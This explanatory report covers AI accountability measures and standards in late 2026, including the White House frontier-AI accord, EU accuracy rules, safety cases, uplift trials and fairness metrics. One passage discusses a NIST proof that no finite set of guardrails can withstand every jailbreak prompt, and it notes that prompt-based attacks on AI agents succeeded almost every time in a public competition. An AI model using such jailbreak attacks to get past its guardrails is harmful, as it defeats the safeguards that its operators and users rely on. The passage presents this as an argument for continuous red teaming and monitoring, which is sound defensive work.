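The White House chose to work through voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House's later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI.) The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

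1. internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing; and
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

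The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

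The companies write the January standards themselves. Under the accord, they also meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They could draw on NIST or ISO standards, but their commitments don't require it.

Because of the order of the deadlines, the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. This does no harm if the auditors wait for the standards, but a company could settle the scope of an audit before anyone knows what the minimum will be.

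The accord does not name fairness as a priority. Its text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, refers to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The words "areas like" leave room for other topics, so a company could add checks for discrimination to its own controls, though the accord contains no request to do so.

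The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a company could even hire the firm that helped design its controls.

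The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The accord itself states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Until then, it commits the companies to outside checks against controls they design themselves, and no court or regulator can enforce those checks under the accord.

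### Britain's market in assurance

In Britain, existing regulators apply current laws, such as those on data protection and equality, to AI. The government wants independent firms to supply much of what it calls AI assurance, which means measuring and evaluating AI systems and communicating the results. Assurance includes testing, auditing and certification.

In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for "trusted third-party AI assurance". Britain already had more than 500 firms selling some form of assurance, by the government's estimate, but customers had no easy way to tell good ones from bad. The government proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics for assurance providers, a description of the skills they need, and guidance on the information that AI companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

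The plan relies on customer demand. An employer might refuse to buy the screening tool without an independent report on its errors, and the maker would then have a commercial reason to pay for one. Rejected applicants are not the customers, though, and an employer may never ask about the miss rate.

Under this plan, following a standard neither replaces nor triggers an outside check, and it gives a company no special protection in court. It may help the company win a contract, which would benefit BSI's certification business, but the government has not required companies to get a certificate before selling AI.

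### The measures compared

None of these measures lets a company avoid a mandatory outside check by following a standard, which the EU could eventually allow for face recognition software.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | Effect of following a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | In force | None required | Helps in court if internal review found the violation |
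| Colorado's 2024 act | Repealed before taking effect | None required | Would have helped in court |
| Colorado's replacement law | Applies from 1 January 2027 | None required | No stated legal effect |
| Illinois frontier law | Applies from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual audit of large frontier developers against their own frameworks | Doesn't replace or trigger the audit |
| California's SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary | An audit to an identified standard is relevant in court |
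| Virginia's HB 797 | Study of auditor licensing | None required | None |
| VET AI Act | Federal bill | Voluntary | Would guide evaluators, without legal protection |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026, control standards by 31 January 2027 | Promised but not legally required | Companies' own standards don't replace the promised audit |
| British assurance plan | Government policy | Voluntary | May help to win customers |

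## What do the standards require on accuracy and safety?

The standards on accuracy and safety mostly require a company to measure its system carefully, choose its own target and write down its reasons. A standard can set a measure (what to count), a procedure (how to run and record a test) or a threshold, and thresholds are by far the rarest.

### Why a bare accuracy figure misleads

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of a system's answers that are correct. Suppose a government office receives 10,000 claims for housing benefit, of which 100 are fraudulent. A detector that flags no claims is 99% accurate, because it is right about the 9,900 honest ones, but it catches no fraud.

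Compare it with two detectors that do flag some claims:

| | Flags nobody | Cautious detector | Broad detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught, out of 100 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged, out of 9,900 | 0 | 20 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | – | 67% | 21% |

The broad detector catches the most fraud and has the lowest accuracy, because its 300 false alarms outnumber the 80 frauds it finds. Its drawback, which the accuracy figure also does not show, is that about four in five of the people it flags are honest.

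*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well.

One remedy is balanced accuracy, which calculates the share of correct answers separately for fraudulent and honest claims and then averages the two. The detector that flags nobody drops to 50%, the cautious one scores 70% and the broad one 88%. Balanced accuracy keeps the honest majority from dominating the result, but it doesn't measure the harm from each kind of mistake, such as the money the office loses when it misses a fraud or the rent an honest family could lose through a false alarm.

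### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, which can include software that checks claims for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions for use. The Act's documentation rules also require them to justify their metrics and report the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people.

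The article does not define "appropriate" or name a metric. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the machine-learning sense of the term. On that definition, a fraud detector that flags nobody should fail the legal requirement even though its statistical accuracy is 99%.

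The article also requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with organisations such as metrology authorities, which specialise in measurement. The recital behind this clause, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the EU's directive on measuring instruments, which limits how large the errors of devices such as water meters and petrol pumps can be.

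AI lacks an agreed measure to be checked against. An inspector can check a petrol pump with a container of known volume because everyone agrees how much a litre is, but officials can disagree about whether a claimant committed fraud or made an honest mistake on a form. A shared benchmark, meaning a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, would at least let buyers compare fraud detectors on equal terms, though somebody would still have to choose the pass mark. The duty to encourage benchmarks has no deadline, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

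### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a developer must make four choices before calling a system accurate enough, and that each involves judging which errors and harms are acceptable. Their example is melanoma detection, but the choices apply equally to the benefits office.

The developer has to pick a metric. ISO/IEC TS 4213 supplies methods for measuring classification performance, and an older report on testing AI, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, calls on developers to justify their metrics by the risks involved. Neither specifies how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm. Suppose the office decides that it is *U* times as bad. Counting each false alarm as 1, the cautious detector's mistakes add up to 60*U* + 20, and the broad detector's to 20*U* + 300. The broad detector is better only if *U* is greater than 7. The paper points out that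 even using such a factor is contentious, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death, for instance, against the efficiency of a health service.

If the developer uses several metrics, it has to decide how to balance them. A common solution is the F-score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the system finds (100% minus the miss rate). Its formula includes a number, β, that controls how much recall counts:

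F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The cautious detector scores higher when β is 1 (50% to 33%), but the broad detector scores higher when β is 2, which gives recall more weight (51% to 43%). A company could therefore reverse the ranking by changing β. Reporting precision and recall separately makes the trade-off visible, but the company then needs a threshold for each.

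Test data should resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Developers often arrange this by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the test set as in the full dataset. Matching age, sex, ethnicity and medical outcome all at once is difficult, and a test set can match each characteristic separately while containing very few older black women, for example. Repeated cases can also distort a test. For instance, splitting one patient's photographs between the training and test sets may give a poor idea of how the system would do on new patients.

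The size of the test matters too. If a detector catches 80 of the 100 frauds in a sample, its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. Developers can estimate this range by bootstrapping, or drawing many new test sets at random from the original data and seeing how much the score varies. If the threshold were 75%, the detector would pass the test but might well catch less than 75% of frauds in use.

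The developer must then choose the threshold itself. If it compares the system with human performance, it has to decide whether the benchmark is an average dermatologist or the best one. The right threshold also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups for high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while software that supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower performance. If the software does something entirely new, there is no existing performance to compare it with.

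### Will the standards leave these choices to the provider?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that the European accuracy standard will mostly set procedures and leave the key choices to providers, subject to later review by the authorities. They expect this because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and because there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

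In its request, the European Commission asks for standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. The drafting work has moved towards a general document. Accuracy originally shared a draft with robustness, prEN 18229-2, but the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists a separate part on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, which began on 4 August 2026. According to the abstract in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, this part provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector. A document that covers benefit claims, job applications and exam marking probably could not set one sensible miss rate for all of them.

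But in the same part of the request, the Commission went beyond procedures and asked for standards that ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy". Where justified, the standards should also provide metrics for certain kinds of AI system and measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels". CEN and CENELEC are therefore allowed to set numerical thresholds for particular uses, which the paper's argument against uniform thresholds doesn't rule out.

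A standard can also restrict a provider's choices without setting a number. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, accepts in JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It nevertheless expects them to contain clear criteria that make a provider's selections "demonstrably appropriate and effective". For the benefits office, a standard could require the developer to

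- report precision and the miss rate separately;
- compare the detector with one that flags nobody;
- give a margin of error for each score; and
- explain why it considers the remaining errors acceptable.

These rules would stop a company from passing off 99% accuracy as success, but it could still choose either the cautious or the broad detector.

The paper's prediction therefore seems right for thresholds but too broad for metrics and test data, where a standard could leave a provider much less freedom. How much freedom remains depends largely on how the committee words the accuracy standard. A provider could easily satisfy a requirement to "justify the choice of metric" with a paragraph of text, while a requirement to report particular metrics would give a regulator something to check.

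Standards for particular technologies could go further. The draft prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for computer vision (software that interprets images). According to iTeh Standards, it is meant to be used with ISO/IEC TS 4213 and a separate draft that defines the vision tasks. The draft could settle how to score a system that finds people in a picture, but the same system might count shoppers or help to steer a car, and those uses need very different limits on how often it misses someone.

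### Standards for running tests

Other standards cover how to plan and carry out tests, chiefly the international ISO/IEC 42119 series. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts existing software testing standards to AI. The tester identifies a system's risks and uses them to select tests, which can cover data quality, model performance and the behaviour of the whole system. Other parts of the series cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and generative AI that responds to written prompts.

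This approach puts the most testing effort where failure would do the most harm, if the tester identifies the right risks. A team that thinks only about lost money may test the fraud detector thoroughly for missed frauds and hardly at all for false alarms.

ISO/IEC also warns in its definition of "ground truth", the label that testers treat as the correct answer, that the label doesn't always match reality. In the benefits office's records, a fraud that nobody discovered appears as an honest claim. If the detector flags it, the test counts a correct answer as a mistake.

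NIST is taking a similar approach in the United States. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft framework in August for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of a single test for everyone. An earlier draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated tests of language models and AI agents. It is meant to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible. Laboratories that follow it should be able to compare scores more easily, but they could still disagree about whether a score is good enough.

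### Safety cases instead of pass marks

An extra difficulty for safety standards is that the worst failures are rare. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a company wants to show by road testing alone that its driverless car is at least as safe. If the car were as dangerous as a human driver, the chance of it covering *N* million miles without a death would be e^(−*N*/100). This falls to 5% only when *N* reaches about 300, so the company would need about 300 million miles without a death to reach the usual 95% confidence. After a major software update, it would have to argue that the old miles still counted.

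UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case instead of a pass mark. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids hitting pedestrians at night, then break this into smaller claims, such as that the sensors work in the dark, that the car can stop in time and that it detects when a sensor is dirty. Each claim needs evidence from track tests, simulations or driving on real roads.

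The standard lists many hazards and common errors that the maker must consider, and it requires an independent assessment of the case. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case still holds once the cars are on the road. If the case assumes that sensors fail once a year and they start failing monthly, the maker must revisit the case.

A safety case puts the company's assumptions in writing, so an assessor can challenge them. But the company decides what counts as acceptably safe, and a skilled writer can produce a persuasive case for a product the company has already decided to sell. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on the assessor's competence and willingness to object.

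ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally, including driver-assistance features. ("PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) It extends car makers' existing safety processes to AI, from the selection of training data to monitoring after sale, and it also relies on a reasoned argument with evidence. It works alongside ISO 26262, an older standard on electronics in cars, which gives numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as less than one failure per 100 million hours for the most safety-critical functions. ISO/PAS 8800 has no comparable figure for how often a neural network may fail to detect a pedestrian. Engineers have long records of how often chips fail, but a network's error rate depends on the weather, the street and what the pedestrian is wearing.

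### Measuring help with harmful tasks

One safety concern about general-purpose AI models is that they could help people do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. CAISSI has drafted voluntary guidance on evaluating this kind of help, called uplift, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

Researchers often measure uplift with a randomised trial. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how many in each group complete a task, usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. Suppose 12 of 60 people succeed without the model and 21 of 60 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 31 points, so a developer could not use the trial to rule out a serious risk.

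Measuring uplift involves choices similar to those behind an accuracy figure. Results from a trial with biology students may not apply well to experienced scientists, and the uplift will look smaller if the comparison group can use a search engine. Researchers also have to decide how closely the substitute task should resemble the real one. Developers sometimes withhold results or details of their methods for safety reasons, which makes these decisions hard for outsiders to check. Even with a precise figure, someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

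### What each document sets

The table leaves out standards on bias, which the next section covers.

| Document | What it mainly sets | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | A goal, and a duty to declare metrics and levels | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measures and procedures for classification | None |
| prEN 18229-4 | General requirements and guidance on accuracy | Still in draft |
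| prEN 18281 | Evaluation methods for computer vision | Still in draft |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Procedures for testing | None |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft | A procedure for designing evaluations | Left to the organisation |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and the topics it must cover | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Procedures and a safety argument for AI in vehicles | None |
| CAISSI's uplift draft | Guidance on evaluation practice | Still in draft |

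### When the system or its use changes

A test measures how one version of a system performs on one set of cases. Suppose a developer tests the broad fraud detector in a region where 10% of claims are fraudulent, and about 75% of the claims it flags turn out to be fraudulent. The developer then sells it to the benefits office, where only 21% of flagged claims are fraudulent. The software is identical and catches the same share of frauds, but the office has far more honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so a larger share of its flags are mistakes.

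A system's performance can also decline while its use stays the same. ISO/IEC defines concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of a system's input data that reduces its performance. For example, fraudsters may learn which claims get flagged and change their stories, or a new benefit may attract applicants unlike any in the training data, and a score from last year would not reflect either change.

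A system that learns from its own results can also reinforce its own bias. If the office investigates only the claims that the detector flags, it will find only the kinds of fraud that the detector already recognises, and training on those cases will reinforce the detector's focus on them. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

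Monitoring can catch some of these changes, but it can be expensive. The office discovers false alarms when it investigates flagged claims, but to count missed frauds it also has to investigate unflagged ones. The broad detector leaves 9,620 claims unflagged, of which 20 are fraudulent, so a random check of 500 would find about one. A reliable estimate of the miss rate would take thousands of investigations, and a standard that requires only "monitoring" lets a company do far fewer.

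### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, about jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that an AI system produces something its rules forbid. NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every such prompt. In its view, the proof supports moving from one-off security checks to continuous monitoring and updating.

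Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it, and runs as follows:

1. A policy blocks a certain set of prompts. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
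2. Choose a large number *n*. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof that some prompt has no program of *n* bits or fewer, the search program outputs that prompt and stops.
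4. The search program is itself short. It needs some fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If it ever stopped, a short program would have output a prompt that provably has no short program. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

Vassilev then infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The statements that the checker can't verify are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. They also concern only prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem would apply even to a chatbot that refused every prompt, although nobody could jailbreak it.

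Vassilev also gives good practical reasons to keep testing a chatbot after its release. They are stronger than the argument from Gödel and don't depend on it. Real systems limit the length of a prompt, but there are still far too many possible prompts to test them all. People can also express the same harmful request in endless ways. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

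The proof also deals with deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show whether a fraud detector will become less accurate through concept drift, which can happen without an attacker. The case for monitoring accuracy depends on evidence that data and uses change.

For security, NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to block newly discovered attacks, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness require more resources than attackers have. NIST does not quantify those resources, so each organisation has to judge when it has done enough.

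## Can a standard say when an AI system is fair?

A standard can specify how to compare an AI system's results for different groups of people. Settling which comparison matters most is much harder, because common measures of fairness usually conflict when the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another. Existing bias standards describe measures and procedures but leave the company to decide which measure matters most.

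### Three measures of fairness

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, such as the ratio of their selection rates. In an extended version of the hiring example, the original 1,000 applicants are group A, and another 1,000 applicants, of whom only 200 are suitable, are group B. The tool has the same precision and miss rate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
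|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants, out of 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable people picked | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable people picked | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Whether the tool is fair depends on the metric:

- **Equal selection rates** (demographic parity) means that the tool picks the same share of each group. It fails, at 50% against 20%.
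- **Equal error rates** (equalised odds) means that both the miss rate and the false positive rate match. It fails on the false positive rate. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, only requires equal miss rates, and the tool passes that.
- **Equal precision** (predictive parity) means that the people it picks are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they come from. It passes.

Each metric reflects a reasonable complaint. Group B supplied half the applicants but got 200 of the 700 interviews. An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The company can answer that suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview in either group, and that employers can trust its picks from both groups equally.

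### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from the base rate, *p*, which is the share of a group that is suitable. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects it to the other measures. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A group of *N* applicants contains *pN* suitable people, and the tool picks *pN* × (1 − miss rate) of them.
2. By the definition of precision, the number of unsuitable people it picks is the number of suitable people it picks × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.
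3. The group contains (1 − *p*)*N* unsuitable people. Dividing the unsuitable picks by this number gives the false positive rate.

The result is

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. The false positive rates then differ too, unless the tool never picks an unsuitable person, in which case both are zero.

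A group's selection rate is *p* × (1 − miss rate) ÷ precision, where *p* is the group's base rate. So if two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, their selection rates are in the same proportion as their base rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) independently proved a parallel result for systems that give people a score instead of a yes or no. It considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of being suitable in each group, people who turn out to be suitable should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who turn out to be unsuitable. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

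The company could rebuild its tool around a different metric, but it would have to give up something else:

| What the company makes equal | Picks, A and B | Precision, A and B | Miss rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Selection rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 500, 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 50%, 20% |
| Both error rates | 500, 320 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 50%, 32% |
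| Selection rate and precision | 200, 200 | 80%, 80% | 68%, 20% | 8%, 5% | 20%, 20% |

In the middle row, the company equalises the error rates by interviewing 120 more unsuitable people from group B, which helps neither the employer nor the suitable applicants. In the last row, it turns away 240 suitable people from group A whom it used to pick. Better software would help but would not remove the conflict. If the company improved the tool until it picked only 25 unsuitable people from group A, both groups would have error rates of 20% and 5%, but precision would be 94% for group A and 80% for group B.

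Some of these adjustments may also be illegal. To get the results in the last two rows, the company would probably have to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An international standard that required equal selection rates could therefore lead an American employer to break the law.

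### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against black defendants. Chouldechova analysed the data ProPublica had published for Broward County, Florida.

COMPAS was unfair by the standard of equal error rates. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk.

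But a given COMPAS score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups, which is the usual test of fairness in educational and psychological testing. Both sides had correct figures but used different definitions of fairness. The error rates above imply a precision of about 62% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Since 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended, the formula makes some difference in error rates unavoidable.

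Chouldechova then shows that the harm depends on what a court does with the rating. If it jails everyone rated high-risk and nobody else, a black defendant who would not have reoffended is about twice as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who would not have. She points out that some agencies instead use such ratings to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a high-risk rating can be a benefit. In that case, the people with most reason to complain are the reoffenders whom the program rated low-risk, and they made up a larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones. A standard for "reoffending software" that treated one error rate as the important one would be wrong for some of the software's uses.

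Equal error rates for whole groups would not show that a system is fair, because the rates could still differ when smaller parts of those groups are compared. In Broward County, the difference in false positive rates persisted among people charged with misdemeanours, the least serious offences, even when they had few previous offences. Somebody has to decide how finely to divide people before checking. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", though she also thinks balancing error rates is desirable in some uses.

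### Who counts as suitable

Precision and error rates are only as accurate as the labels in the test data. Suppose that 400 applicants in group B are suitable, but the recruiters who labelled the data recognised only 200 of them. The tool picks 200 applicants from group B. Even if all of them are suitable, it has missed half of the suitable applicants, while the miss rate measured against the labels is 20%.

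The best reason for using selection rates is that they don't depend on these labels. But they also ignore real differences in suitability, so a gap in selection rates isn't enough to tell whether the cause is the tool, the labels or something that happened long before anyone applied.

Companies sometimes try to prevent discrimination by deleting race or sex from the data. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this does not work, because other information can reveal what the company removed. A hiring model can infer an applicant's sex from their schools or hobbies. Deleting the information can also make discrimination harder to find, since nobody can compare results by group without knowing who belongs to each group.

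### The four-fifths rule

The United States has had a numerical test for hiring procedures since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage, which the guidelines call adverse impact.

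The hiring tool's ratio is 20% ÷ 50%, or 0.4, so it fails badly. To pass without changing its picks from group A, it would have to pick 400 people from group B, at least half of them unsuitable. It could also pass by cutting its picks from group A to 250, but it would then reject at least half of that group's suitable applicants.

An employer that fails the four-fifths rule hasn't necessarily broken the law. Under Title VII, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the rule helps only with this step. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that succeeds can still lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

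The four-fifths rule is also unreliable for small numbers. If a tool picks 25 of 50 applicants from one group and 19 of 50 from another, the ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails. If it picked one more from the second group, the ratio would be 0.8 and it would pass. With so few applicants, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 1.19. With 5,000 applicants in each group and the same percentages, the range would be 0.73 to 0.79, and the failure would be clear. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) gives methods for calculating these ranges. The guidelines allow agencies to disregard large differences that rest on small numbers, and to act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant.

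#### Its legal standing in December 2026

The federal government is trying to get rid of the guidelines that contain the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines were still in effect but unconstitutional. The opinion would narrow disparate-impact claims to practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

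The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But federal agencies have started to act on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

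The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. It scheduled the final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC had not published a final rule by early December.

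Even if it does, Title VII will still allow disparate-impact claims by private individuals and state agencies. Employers would also lose the guidelines' explanation of how to prove that a test is related to a job. According to National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will continue to treat those methods as persuasive.

#### The argument behind it

The legal fight is about values as well as procedure. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that judging employers by results pressures them to make decisions based on race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than other candidates on a promotion exam. The department could use the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the candidates' race. It chose the second option, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination.

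The case for judging fairness by results goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court decision about Duke Power, a company that required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to how well people did the job, and both excluded black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because otherwise an employer with no bad motive could keep an unnecessary barrier in place.

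A committee that put a minimum ratio into an AI standard would be taking a position in this argument. The American agencies that chose four-fifths at least had authority to enforce the law. Voters can also hold a later administration to account for dropping that number, but they have no such power over a standards committee.

### What the bias standards do

The main bias standards avoid choosing between the metrics.

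| Document | What it mainly contains | Limit on differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Sources of bias, and metrics for assessing it | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Ways to reduce unwanted bias while building a system | None |
| IEEE 7003 | A process for identifying, documenting and monitoring bias | None |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Methods for measuring and reporting differences in biometric performance | None |
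| prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias | Still in draft |

ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report, so it explains but sets no requirements. Its metrics include equal selection rates and equal error rates. If the proportion of suitable applicants differs between groups, the hiring tool can equalize selection rates and both false positive and false negative rates only by picking suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes it useless. A company can choose the metric on which its product looks best and truthfully state that it used a method from an ISO document.

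ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers what to do about bias after finding it, such as collecting more data on a neglected group or adjusting the model. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it in Europe as a technical specification, which is less than a full standard. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) says that this document and a related European report on data avoid the question of what bias is and how to correct it properly. It suggests that this is because international consensus is hard to reach on such a political subject.

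IEEE 7003 is a process standard that requires a developer to consider who might be affected, check whether the data represents them and keep a record of its decisions about bias, called a bias profile. For the hiring tool, the profile might record that the company noticed the gap in selection rates, considered it and kept the tool unchanged. A regulator or court could at least examine that record.

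The biometrics standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, can be much more specific about measurement because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Testers therefore have a correct answer, and the two main mistakes are easy to define: matching two different people and failing to match two pictures of one person. The standard explains how to compare both error rates across demographic groups, which is useful because testers have found large differences in some face recognition software. It doesn't set a limit on the acceptable difference at a border gate or in a police investigation.

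#### Bias "unwanted by" the provider

The European draft, prEN 18283, matters more than the others because companies that follow it could eventually gain a presumption of conformity. Its scope, published in CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias in data and bias from the design of the algorithm. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what they themselves have specified for the system.

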